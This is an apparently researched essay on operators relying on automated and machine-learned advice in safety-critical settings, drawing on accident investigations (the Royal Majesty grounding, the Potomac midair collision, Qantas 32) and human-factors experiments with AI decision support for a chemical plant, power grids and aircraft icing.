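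The officers of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* had plenty of time and no conflicting instructions. The ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard when it ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

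About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the ship's satellite-navigation (GPS) antenna had come loose. The GPS unit then switched to dead reckoning, as it was designed to. Dead reckoning starts from a known position and adds the distance and direction the ship has travelled, using its speed log and gyrocompass. It does not account for wind, current or waves (NTSB, 1995).

The voyage lasted about another 34 hours, so a 17-mile error means the ship drifted sideways at an average of only half a mile an hour. The position on the screen kept changing smoothly, as it would with a good satellite signal, with no jump that an officer might notice. According to BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*, the only signs of trouble were a brief alarm during the busy departure and a small "DR" on the GPS display.

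The autopilot steered by the same positions. The GPS unit's output marked them as invalid, but the NTSB (1997) found that the autopilot was not programmed to check for those marks, so it could not detect that the positions had become estimates.

The autopilot also had an alarm that would sound if two position readings differed by more than 200 metres. The ship strayed more than 26 kilometres without setting it off. The alarm would have caught many GPS faults, but it probably missed this one because the autopilot compared the GPS position with its own dead reckoning. Once the GPS unit was dead reckoning too, both positions depended on the same speed log and gyrocompass and were wrong by the same amount.

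The officers had reason to doubt the display. Professional Mariner reports that a lookout saw high red lights, but nobody told the captain. Later the port lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", and the second officer acknowledged this but did nothing. The bridge also had a radar and a Loran-C receiver, which finds a ship's position from radio stations on land. After the ship ran aground, increasing the radar's range showed the coast of Nantucket about ten miles to the north-west, and a plot from the Loran-C data confirmed the true position. Earlier that evening, either check would probably have taken a minute or two.

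The NTSB criticised the bridge system's design, the layout of its displays and the international standards for training officers to use such equipment. A prominent warning that the satellite signal had been lost would probably have prevented this accident. Regularly comparing the GPS position with Loran-C would also have prevented it, and would have caught errors that a GPS unit cannot detect in itself.

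### The Cambrian line: speed limits that never left the computer

The signallers on the Cambrian line in Wales had less reason for doubt. The line has few traditional signals. Instead, since 2011 a computer has sent each train its permitted speed, which the driver reads on a display in the cab. Temporary speed restrictions slow trains near some level crossings so that people crossing have enough warning.

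On the evening of 19 October 2017, the signalling computer restarted automatically and failed to upload these speed restrictions. Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* reports that a screen still showed them as loaded and ready to send. The next morning, four trains ran without the restrictions. A 2019 report with the same title, by Britain's rail accident investigators (RAIB), records that one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h. There was no accident.

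The people at greatest risk were those crossing the line, who had no display. Suppose someone at a crossing can see 170 metres along the track. A train covers that distance in about 20 seconds at 30 km/h, but in less than 8 seconds at 80 km/h. A person who needs 12 seconds to cross would have time if the slower train had just come into view, but not if the faster one had.

The RAIB's *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018) describes how a driver discovered the fault and told the signaller that the cab display did not reflect the speed restrictions. Modern Railways reports that the restrictions were long-standing and that the signallers had no indication of anything abnormal. The driver presumably remembered the restrictions from earlier trips, without relying on the signalling computer. If the restrictions had been a day old, or the driver new to the line, the fault could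 have lasted much longer.

The signallers' screen showed what the computer was supposed to send, so looking at it more often or more carefully would not have revealed what the trains were receiving. To check independently, a signaller would have needed evidence from the trains, such as the speed limit on a driver's display. Asking a driver for this by radio would have taken a few seconds, but signallers had no reason to do so after every restart unless a procedure required it.

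Making the signalling system safe again took longer than finding the fault. The rail regulator's letter in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024) recorded two of the RAIB's recommendations as closed in March 2024, more than six years after the incident involving the four trains.

### Washington: an alert that sounded like all the others

On 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The control tower's conflict alert had started 26 seconds before the impact, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

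Three rule-based algorithms can trigger this alert. One checks for conflicts on straight paths, another for conflicts during manoeuvres, and the third for aircraft already close together. Whichever one triggers it, the controller hears the same tone and sees the same flashing "CA" beside both aircraft and an entry in a list. The controller therefore learns which two aircraft might be in conflict, but not how serious the conflict is or how soon they might collide.

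Such alerts were routine. In the 30 minutes before the collision, the alert tone was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. Some of these transmissions picked up the same continuing alert, and the radar recording of the last 18 minutes shows five separate alerts. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. A high share would be expected because real conflicts are rare. Controllers said they often received alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, or for conflicts they had already dealt with.

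The controller had reason to think this one was already dealt with. About two minutes before the collision, he had told the helicopter's crew about the jet. The instructor pilot replied that it was in sight and asked for visual separation, which meant the crew would keep clear of the jet by eye. The controller approved the request. The jet was then 6.5 nautical miles away, one of five airplanes approaching in the dark. The NTSB concluded that the instructor had not positively identified the jet.

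The controller responded to the alert rather than dismissing it as a false alarm. Within about six seconds, part of which he spent finishing an exchange with another helicopter, he asked the Black Hawk's crew whether they had the jet in sight, and the instructor again said yes.

The question was not an independent check, because if the instructor was watching the wrong airplane, a second answer would be wrong for the same reason as the first. The NTSB (2026) points out in a presentation that the controller did not give the jet's direction or distance. With those two facts, the crew would have known which part of the sky to search and would have been less likely to answer about another airplane.

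Before the instructor answered the question, the controller also told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor answered 15 seconds before the collision.

American procedures provide a stronger response when aircraft are unsafely close, a "traffic alert" that advises a turn or a climb "immediately". The NTSB listed the lack of such alerts to either crew and the controller's high workload among the causes. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he was handling 12 aircraft in the last 90 seconds and had told his supervisor about ten minutes earlier that he felt a little overwhelmed.

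The NTSB recommended that conflict alerts indicate how severe a conflict is, which it expects would help controllers react faster to the most critical ones. In this accident, a faster reaction could have saved only a few of the 26 seconds. A more urgent alert might have helped more by prompting the controller to order a turn instead of asking a question.

The jet's TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. It gave no instruction to climb or descend because it is designed not to do so close to the ground, so the priority rule adopted after Überlingen did not apply. The NTSB's simulations suggest that a newer version, modified to give instructions at lower altitudes, would have cut the risk of this collision by more than 90%.

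According to General Aviation News (2026), the jet's crew could have been warned earlier, 59 seconds before the collision, if their aircraft had been able to receive position broadcasts from other aircraft. The helicopter's crew had tablets with an app that could have warned them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch the tablets when flying low, and their helmets could not play the app's alerts.

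According to the NTSB, the main causes were that the Federal Aviation Administration had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and that the air traffic system relied too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. An alert 26 seconds before impact had to compensate for both problems, and improving the alerts would not have removed either one.

### Qantas 32: a flood of messages and time to read them

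On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst as the aircraft climbed through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore. Debris damaged the aircraft's structure and many of its systems, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013). The aircraft's monitoring computer lists failures and the actions pilots should take for each. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight's QF32 crew's "professional" response* mentions reports of more than 50 warnings, covering the other engines, hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls, brakes and fuel. The crew worked through them and landed safely back in Singapore with all 469 people aboard.

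The crew had time because the aircraft could still fly. They stayed in the air near the airport and spent about 50 minutes on the initial procedures. If there were 50 messages, that was roughly a minute per message, compared with 2.4 seconds per alarm at Milford Haven. The Qantas messages also came with actions to take, so the crew could deal with them one by one.

The flight also had more pilots than usual. CAPA's *Inflight engine failure* reports five on board: the three rostered pilots, a captain training to assess other pilots, and another captain supervising that training. While two pilots flew the aircraft and worked through the messages, others could look up performance figures, inspect the damage from the cabin and question what those two were doing.

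The captain, Richard de Crespigny, has since said that keeping track of everything that had failed became too much partway through, so he asked instead what still worked and whether it was enough to land. This is a much smaller question, because a pilot doesn't need to understand every electrical fault to know that the aircraft has enough fuel, control and braking for one landing.

Before the approach, the crew also tested part of the answer directly by flying gentle manoeuvres at a safe height to see whether the aircraft responded properly. This evidence came from the aircraft's own motion, so a damaged sensor or misleading message could not easily corrupt it.

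The crew did not follow every recommendation. Some messages called for moving fuel between tanks, but the crew held back because they were not sure which parts of the damaged fuel system were intact. The computer's advice assumed the kinds of failures its designers had foreseen, and the crew had time to ask whether this failure was one of them.

None of this separates the effect of time from that of the extra pilots or the captain's change of approach. Überlingen gives some reason to think that time mattered most. The Tupolev also had five flight crew, all experienced. One of them, a copilot with no official duties on that flight, read the TCAS instruction aloud within three seconds and again at the end. The crew therefore had the right information, but they had only 33 seconds to notice that they disagreed, settle the matter and reverse the manoeuvre, whereas a pilot with a doubt on Qantas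 32 could raise it and wait for an answer.

### What the investigations do not count

In the four failures, the operators usually lacked a fact about the advice itself. The Tupolev's crew did not know that TCAS had told the Boeing to descend, although the system's design implied it. *Royal Majesty*'s officers did not realise that their displayed position had become an estimate, and the Cambrian signallers could not see that the speed restrictions had not reached the trains. The Washington controller could not tell a serious alert from a trivial one. Knowing more about flying, navigation or signalling would have done little to reveal these facts. Knowing how the advisory system worked, and what it would look like when it failed, might have helped more, at least on the ship and in the Tupolev.

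Five cases cannot show how often systems fail silently. Investigators found the Cambrian fault because a driver reported a problem, and the one on *Royal Majesty* because the ship hit a shoal. A display that is wrong for a day and then corrects itself without causing harm will rarely lead to a report. Silent failures are therefore probably more common, and less often harmful, than the accident record suggests.

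The decisive signal also stands out more in hindsight. In Washington, the controller heard it after at least four other alerts in 18 minutes, a rate of about 17 an hour. A rule requiring him to order an immediate turn at every alert would have saved 67 lives that night. Over a year, it would also send many aircraft on sudden turns through crowded airspace, some of which could create new conflicts. The accident report describes the full benefit of such a rule but omits these drawbacks.

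The Qantas lesson is subject to survivorship bias. De Crespigny's change of approach is well known because the aircraft landed. If a crew had set aside the computer's list in the same way and crashed, the investigators might have named this as a cause. Crews who follow the list and land safely attract little attention. If, to use invented numbers, his approach would save nine such crews in ten and following the list would save nineteen in twenty, his approach would be the worse choice, even though one famous landing would still make it look like a good one.

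Organisations also tend to judge a practice safe when it has not yet caused an accident. The air traffic control centre in Zurich had left one controller alone at night for years, and this looked safe because there had been no collision.

Correcting for this requires studying ordinary cases as well. The NTSB cites a 2007 study in which Allendoerfer and colleagues examined 607 conflict alerts from 22 American air traffic facilities. Around airports, controllers made no response to 44% of them, and none of those cases led to an operational error. In 67% of the cases where controllers did act, they had done so before the alert. Ignoring an alert was therefore usually the right decision, but 607 alerts are far too few to show how often ignoring one would be fatal.

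## What changes when the advice comes from machine learning?

The software in all of these accidents followed rules and equations that engineers had written. To build a machine-learned adviser, engineers instead choose a type of model and collect examples, and a training program adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Adelard points out that the training data then serve as the system's specification, since nobody has written down the correct output for every input.

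Consider a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. A pump draws liquid methanol out of a storage tank, and nitrogen flows in to fill the space. If the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps running, the pressure falls, air can get in, and the tank may then hold a flammable mixture. Suppose the plant has a model, trained on three years of its own records, that recommends how far to open the nitrogen valve. (The plant exists as a simulator, but this model and its mistakes are invented.)

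### Unfamiliar conditions and drifting sensors

Readings taken once a minute for three years total about 1.58 million. Suppose the plant ran on its backup nitrogen supply only twice in those years, for half an hour each time. Those 60 readings are about 0.004% of the data, so a model could get every one wrong and still be right 99.996% of the time. When the main supply fails again, the model may recommend a valve opening that would have suited the main supply, and nothing about the recommendation will look unusual.

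Adelard considers a machine-learning system more likely to behave unexpectedly on inputs that its training data represent poorly, such as those that arise when another component fails. This is also when an operator most needs advice.

Older software shares this weakness. Enbridge's leak detector, for example, worked only when the pipe was full of liquid. But that was a known assumption, and the analysts had a procedure for when to distrust the software. Engineers can't easily write such a procedure for a learned model. According to Adelard, a systematic analysis of which inputs will cause errors is essentially impossible, and testing only partly makes up for this, because a model's output can change abruptly between two tested inputs. A model that gives good advice at pump powers of 40% and 60% may still give bad advice at 50%. Forty instruments with only ten levels each have 10⁴⁰ combinations,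 far too many to test.

A drifting pressure gauge affects both fixed-limit alarms and learned models. If the gauge reads 1% too high, an engineer can work out that a fixed-limit alarm will sound when the true pressure is about 1% below the limit. A learned model may combine forty readings in a way that nobody can trace. The same drift might then hardly change its advice, or might change it sharply in one part of its range.

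A learned model can go wrong even if every gauge is accurate. If the plant fits a larger pump, the records the model learned from no longer show how pump power affects tank pressure. Adelard calls such changes data drift and considers AI more prone to it than conventional software, because training favours accuracy in the conditions most common in the data. Engineers can train the model on a wider range of conditions. This makes it more reliable when the plant changes but may make it less accurate at first. An equation for tank pressure would also be wrong after the pump change, but an engineer could probably correct it with a figure from the pump's data sheet.

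### Summaries, updates and missing rules

Suppose the plant also uses a language model to summarise the night's log for the morning operator. The summary correctly lists steady tank pressure, the nitrogen valve in automatic and no active alarms, but it leaves out the log's record that a technician switched the tank to the backup supply at 4 a.m. The operator has no false statement to catch and would have to read the log to find the omission, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

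Conventional displays also leave things out. The control panel at Milford Haven, for example, gave no overview of the process. Because a fixed display leaves out the same things every day, operators can learn what to look up elsewhere. A language model, however, may mention a supply change on Monday and omit one on Tuesday. Adelard also warns that fluent text leads people to assume a language model understands the plant when it may not.

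Suppose engineers retrain the valve model with more examples of the backup supply. On 10,000 test cases, the old version made 300 errors and the new one makes 200, but 80 of those 200 could be in cases that the old version got right. Adelard expects retraining to change a model's behaviour in ways that engineers cannot feasibly predict, including on inputs unrelated to the fault they were fixing. Engineers therefore have to repeat far more of the testing than after an update to conventional software, where they can more easily show that a change did not affect the rest of the program.

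Updates can also make operators' experience out of date, including their sense of which advice to check. An operator may have learned over several months that the old version gives poor advice during start-ups. The new version may instead make errors in routine operation, where the operator has stopped looking for them.

Learned advice also lacks a written rule to compare it with. A conventional low-pressure alarm sounds when the pressure is below a stated limit, and an operator can compare the two numbers in seconds. The operator has no such rule for checking a model's recommendation to open the valve to 62%. Adelard notes that if engineers could work out the right output for every input, they would probably program it directly. A surprising recommendation, such as slowing the pump before touching the valve, may therefore be a mistake or a better solution than people would have found, and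 the operator may not be able to tell which.

During an emergency, the lack of written rules in machine learning matters less than it seems. Engineers had written every equation in the older software for the Ohio grid and Enbridge's pipeline, but nobody in either control room could have recalculated the grid's state or the pipeline's flow by hand. Written rules help more before an emergency, when engineers can work out where the software will fail, and afterwards, when investigators want to know why it failed.

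### How the CISC system makes a recommendation

The EU-funded project CISC (Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical systems) built an adviser for the simulated formaldehyde plant. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) describe its two main parts in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. One works out what has gone wrong and what to do about it, and the other calculates an exact control setting.

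The first part is a dynamic influence diagram. This is a map of causes and effects in the plant, with a probability for each link, which also includes the actions an operator could take and how good or bad each outcome would be. "Dynamic" means that the map repeats for successive moments, so the plant's earlier state affects the estimate of its present one. Given the current readings, the diagram assigns a probability *P* to each possible fault *hⱼ*. It then scores each action *a* by the average value *U* of its outcomes:

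*EU(a) = Σⱼ U(a, hⱼ) P(hⱼ | readings)*

The system recommends the action with the highest score. Suppose, with invented numbers, there is an 80% chance that the automatic nitrogen control has failed and a 20% chance that only the gauge is faulty. Leaving the valve alone carries a penalty of 100 if the control has failed and none otherwise, so its score is −80. Taking manual control carries a penalty of 1 if the control has failed and 5 if it has not, so its score is −1.8, and the system recommends manual control. This method extends the earlier rule for acting on doubtful warnings to any number of faults and actions.

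The second part uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error. It tries control settings on a simulated plant and receives a score after each one. In the CISC system, the score is the total distance between the plant's measured values and their targets, with a minus sign:

*score = −Σᵢ |measured valueᵢ − targetᵢ|*

Over many trials, the program learns which settings give the highest total score over time, not just at the next step. The project trained separate programs, or agents, for different faults. Once the diagram identifies a fault, it activates the agent for that fault, which proposes a numerical setting, such as how far to open a valve.

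The design also checks this number against the diagram, which works with ranges of values. The operator sees the agent's exact number only if it falls within the diagram's range, and otherwise sees just the range. Engineers built the diagram from expert knowledge and physical equations, so the check may catch errors in what the agent has learned. The check is not fully independent, because a drifting gauge could cause errors in both the diagram's range and the agent's number.

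A box on the operator's screen shows the root cause, a shortened procedure and the recommended setting, sometimes before any alarm sounds. A button blinks when the recommendation changes. The operator decides whether to follow it.

### What happened when people used it

Abbas and colleagues tested the system with 47 chemical engineering students, who each worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, automatic control of the tank pressure failed, and participants had to adjust the nitrogen by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed. Participants had to switch to a backup that started slowly and reduce the pump power to keep the pressure from falling too far in the meantime. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. Only a worker in the field could repair the fault, so participants had to control the reactor's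 temperature until it was fixed.

Both groups had an alarm list and procedures on the screen, and one also had the AI's recommendations. The paper lists 23 people in the group without AI and 25 in the group with it, which makes 48, not 47. A preprint contains the same mismatch, which hardly affects the results but is one of several inconsistencies.

People with AI support reacted and recovered the plant faster, and set the controls closer to the values in the written procedures. They had fewer alarms and reported less workload. The final consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

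The published paper also reports better overall performance with AI. The preprint, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), reported the opposite. The published result is more plausible because the overall rating depends largely on recovery time, and the group with AI recovered faster.

The effect on situation awareness is less clear. The published paper's abstract and conclusion report that it rose with AI, but the results section reports that it fell. The results section is a better guide because it describes the questionnaire scores directly, and these were lower with AI on both awareness measures. A fall would also fit recordings of where participants looked, which showed that they concentrated on the AI's suggestion more than on the procedures. But participants who had more alarms also tended to score higher on one of the awareness measures,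 so the lower scores with AI may partly reflect fewer alarms, which left participants with less to keep track of.

Abbas and colleagues trained the agents on these scenarios and treated their recommendations here as close to ideal. The experiment therefore shows how people use good advice, but does not test whether they would notice a recommendation based on a drifting gauge or an unfamiliar fault. One participant who used both the AI's suggestions and the written procedures took longer to recover and had more alarms than another who relied on the AI and used its exact settings. Two participants are too few to prove much, but we would expect a difference in that direction when the advice is this good. If the advice had been faulty, the slower participant might have done better.

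### Exact advice in an alarm flood

The advice was hardest to use in the third scenario. Participants with AI set the controls less accurately and reported a higher workload than in the easier scenarios. This may be partly because the recommended cooling setting rose and fell in waves, so following it required constant, abrupt adjustments while alarms kept arriving.

An agent that learned by acting immediately may give poor advice to someone who acts late. Suppose the recommended setting rises and falls once every two minutes. An operator who is a minute behind will turn the cooling down just as the latest recommendation is to turn it up. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the agent needs to allow for human delay. A slower, less exact recommendation that an operator could follow might work better than a theoretically ideal one.

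*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), the project's later paper, separates the scenarios. It analyses data from 87 of the 92 people recruited, who were mostly chemical engineering students. The first of four groups had basic support. The second also had a system that filtered and prioritised alarms, the third had all of that plus on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of that plus the AI. Comparing the third and fourth groups, with 21 people each in the analysis, shows what the AI added.

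| Scenario | Significant differences with AI |
|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms, fewer procedures opened |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Faster reaction and recovery, more accurate settings, fewer alarms, better final consequences |
| Reactor cooling fails, with an alarm flood | More alarms acknowledged |

The benefits in the first two scenarios are clearer than in the 2024 paper, which averaged each person's results across scenarios. Both papers use the same simulated plant and faults, and apparently some of the same participants, so the second is better seen as a closer look at the first experiment than as a separate confirmation.

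The AI made no statistically significant difference to the error rate in any scenario. However, with groups of 21, a large difference could have gone undetected. For example, if ten people in one group had failed and five in the other, the difference would not have been significant.

In the alarm flood scenario, an error meant letting the reactor reach its second, higher temperature alarm. The only addition that significantly lowered the error rate was alarm prioritisation, which needs no machine learning. This result is tentative, because Amazu and colleagues made 31 comparisons between the same two groups, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. Still, an engineer with a limited budget might reasonably deal with the alarm flood before buying an AI to help operators through it.

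It is also unclear how much of the AI's benefit came from machine learning, because no group in the experiment had the influence diagram alone. Engineers built the diagram by hand, and it detected the faults and chose the procedures. The learned agents supplied only the exact settings. Decision support can help without such agents. In an experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, cited by Abbas and colleagues, a system for identifying the right procedure in a nuclear plant cut errors and decision time by 25% each among 32 graduate students.

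The 2024 paper also describes a learned model that predicts when an operator is about to fail. It is a hidden Markov model, which infers a hidden state from a sequence of observed events, in this case plant readings, alarms and the operator's actions on the screen. In the alarm flood, the model's predictions of failure were 95.8% accurate, and some came well before the failure. The researchers identified the hidden state that signalled failure by comparing the states with the known outcomes, so the model may be less accurate with new operators. A supervisor could use a working version to decide whom to help first.

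### Power grids, railways and air traffic

A second European project, AI4REALNET, is developing AI advice for power grids, railways and air traffic. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027, with a budget of about €4 million, and its partners include the grid operators TenneT and France's RTE. In the presentation *AINETUS*, the project's coordinator, Bessa, explains why grid operators might want advice from machine learning. Existing control-room tools use physics to reach robust answers but can be too slow for some real-time decisions.

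One of these decisions is how to connect the lines at substations. Changing the connections can divert power from an overloaded line without cutting anyone off, but the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly with the number of switches. Twenty switches with two positions each allow about a million arrangements. If simulating each one takes a tenth of a second, trying them all takes about 29 hours. An agent trained on a simulated grid could suggest ten promising arrangements almost immediately, and the physical simulation could then test them in one second.

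Using machine learning this way avoids several problems in the formaldehyde example. The agent's suggestions may be poor if its training did not cover the present conditions, but the simulation can show whether they would overload another line. The operator has a written rule to check the advice against, and a computer can apply that rule in time. The simulation still needs accurate readings and an up-to-date map of the grid. An out-of-date map, like the one that disabled the state estimator in 2003, could cause errors in both the agent's suggestions and the simulation.

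AI4REALNET is also developing a neural network that estimates the power flows in a grid, to replace part of the simulation. Its training rewards estimates that obey physical laws, such as the power flowing into a substation matching the power flowing out. The network may be much faster than the simulation, but checking a plan with it relies on a second learned model, which may be wrong in the same unfamiliar conditions as the first. It therefore seems better to use the slower simulation for the last ten candidates.

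GridOptions, an AI adviser for power grids, is already in use in a control room. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes it as the first AI-based decision support tool that a transmission system operator has deployed. The tool gives operators several options with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

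After a delay or a breakdown, railway dispatchers have to reschedule and reroute trains. Bessa outlines a method in which a slow program first works out the best routes for a set of example problems. Training then adjusts a faster program until its routes resemble the best ones. The faster program gives the dispatcher a good plan in time to use it, whereas the slow program's better plan would arrive too late. The fast program's plans may be worse on a day unlike any of the examples, such as one with several breakdowns at once. A conventional program can still check whether two trains would need the same piece of track at the same time.

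The time available for checking advice can vary greatly within air traffic management. A controller may have under a minute to judge advice about two converging aircraft. Planners balance traffic and staffing up to seven days before the flights, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues say this gives them ample time to review an automated recommendation. AI4REALNET has worked on dividing airspace into sectors, using a method that lets people steer the search for a good arrangement.

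The project has prepared to test its systems under difficult conditions. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on the European Commission's research site, lists 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, with programs that simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures. It also describes methods for assessing operators' trust and workload. The report covers work up to September 2025 and gives no results from trials with operators. Bessa announced plans to combine the project's components on a virtual machine at RTE in April 2026. That would show whether the components work together, which is necessary before the project can fairly test whether they help operators.

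Researchers in Britain have worked on a more demanding test for air traffic control, because academic work often simplifies the job too much. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) assess AI agents, with the help of expert instructors, on the simulator exercises that trainee controllers take under a curriculum certified by the regulator. The method tests whether an agent can do a controller's work, so a good result would be evidence about the quality of its advice, but not about whether a controller could spot its mistakes in time.

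### When is learned advice worth its risks?

The main argument for learned advice is that it can give operators time they would not otherwise have, as Honeywell's forecaster did at Port Arthur. A person might find the same patterns by studying months of readings, but not while running a coker. A reliable conventional system is also not always available. In Spain in 2025, operators had no advance indicator of how little further voltage rise the grid could tolerate. A learned indicator that was often wrong might still have been better than none, provided that acting on a false warning did little harm.

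The case is harder when a plant already has conventional software that works fairly well. Suppose that software is right 95% of the time in all conditions. A learned system is right 99% of the time in familiar conditions but only 60% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If *s* is the share of cases that are unfamiliar, the learned system makes fewer errors when:

*0.01(1 − s) + 0.40s < 0.05*

This holds when *s* is below about 10%. But mistakes in unfamiliar conditions are likely to do more harm, because the plant may already be in trouble. If each does ten times as much harm as a mistake in routine operation, the learned system does less harm overall only when *s* is below about 1.1%.

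A plant could also use the learned system in familiar conditions and the conventional one in the rest, which would be better than using either alone. This requires someone to recognise when conditions have become unfamiliar to the model. An operator may know that the tank is on its backup nitrogen supply without knowing that the model was trained on only 60 readings taken in that condition.

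## Should the system show data, a diagnosis or an instruction, and should it explain itself?

If a screen shows only a recommended valve opening, the operator can't tell from it that the plant is running on its backup supply. A full set of readings may reveal this, but the operator has to find it among them. The designer therefore has to decide how much of the reasoning to leave to the operator.

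The right response to ice on an aircraft, for example, depends on where the ice is. Ice can make the wings stall, which means they stop producing enough lift. It can also stall the tailplane, the small wing at the back that keeps the aircraft balanced. To recover from a wing stall, the pilot pushes the nose down and adds power. To recover from a tailplane stall, the pilot does nearly the opposite, pulling back and retracting the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one for the other will make the stall worse.

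| Form of advice | What the pilot sees | What the pilot still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Airspeed falling, more power needed, unusual trim adjustments by the autopilot | Work out whether there is ice, where it is and how to respond |
| Diagnosis | "Ice on tailplane" | Choose the response |
| Instruction | "Pull back, retract flaps" | Decide whether to obey |

Pilots without an aid often have poor evidence of icing. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, describe a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they mainly detected ice by looking for it. But pilots can't always see the tailplane, and they look for ice only if they already suspect it. The instruments are ambiguous too, because a long, gentle downdraft can slow an aircraft much as ice does.

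Recording more data does not by itself help operators who cannot analyze it in time. When an American Eagle airliner rolled out of control in icing near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994, its flight recorder was logging 96 quantities. Investigators later used them to find the cause, but the crew had no such analysis during the flight.

### Wrong advice about ice

*Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) compared these forms of advice in a study of 27 pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a display showing where ice had formed, and nine had a display recommending a response. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. The simulator moved and reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so the pilots had some evidence besides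 the aid. The aid was right 70% of the time.

Pilots with either display handled icing better than pilots without an aid when the display was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong advice did the most harm when it came as an instruction or when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate advice and 89% with inaccurate advice, according to a chart by Bragg's team, which included Sarter.

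The chart does not separate diagnoses from instructions, and it may not cover every approach. But if those rates held across all approaches, pilots with an aid that was right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of cases (0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89%), more often than with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without it.

An instruction may be harder to check than a diagnosis because the pilot first has to work out what problem it is meant to fix. A pilot who reads "ice on tailplane" can check whether the controls are shaking, but one who reads "pull back" first has to remember that this is the response to a tailplane stall. The pilot then has to recall what such a stall feels like and compare that with what the aircraft is doing. This takes only a few seconds, but the pilot may not have that long during a stall.

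Sarter and Schroeder concluded that diagnoses may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, drawing on the same experiment, suggest instructions for urgent problems such as a stall, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and diagnoses when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. Their advice supports both options for a stall close to the ground, the case they studied, because it is urgent and the wrong response can be fatal.

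### How reliable does an instruction have to be?

A small calculation shows how to weigh the two considerations. Suppose the system is right with probability *p*. When it is right, an instruction leads to a good outcome more often than a diagnosis does, by an amount *a*, because the operator acts sooner. When it is wrong, an instruction leads to a bad outcome more often than a diagnosis does, by an amount *b*, because the operator is less likely to notice. If all bad outcomes are equally harmful, the instruction is better when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, or:

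*p > b/(a + b)*

An operator with half an hour will nearly always choose the right action from a correct diagnosis, so an instruction adds little. The operator also has a fair chance of catching a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the operator takes the wrong action after a correct diagnosis 2% of the time (*a* = 0.02) and catches a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time (*b* = 0.30). With these invented values, an instruction is the better choice only if the system is right more than about 94% of the time.

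An operator with ten seconds may act too late on a correct diagnosis, and is unlikely to catch a wrong one. If *a* is now 0.20 and *b* is 0.05, the instruction is better whenever the system is right more than 20% of the time. (A system that unreliable would probably be worse than none, which is a separate test it has to pass.)

The threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong action does. If each bad outcome from obeying a wrong instruction does ten times as much harm as one from acting too late, the threshold for the operator with ten seconds rises from 20% to about 71%. So Bragg and colleagues' advice does not really contradict itself, but a designer can't apply it to a stall without an estimate of how often the aid is right.

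### When the system does more of the work

A diagnosis can mislead people as much as an instruction if they cannot quickly tell that it is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to look after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, the students had to identify it, order the right repair and keep the air breathable for the minute the repair took.

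One group of 14 had no aid, a second received a diagnosis, and a third received a diagnosis with a list of actions. The fourth group's system also carried out the actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis, so it was not purely advisory. After 18 correct diagnoses, each aid gave a wrong one.

| Help from the system | Average time to identify a fault | Average time with oxygen out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
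|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis, list and automatic execution | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault, the nineteenth, correctly. People with an aid still did better overall, because they were right about nearly all of the first 18 faults, compared with roughly 91% for the unaided group, and fewer than half of them got the nineteenth wrong. In a plant where the nineteenth fault was the dangerous one, that mistake would matter more than the better overall score.

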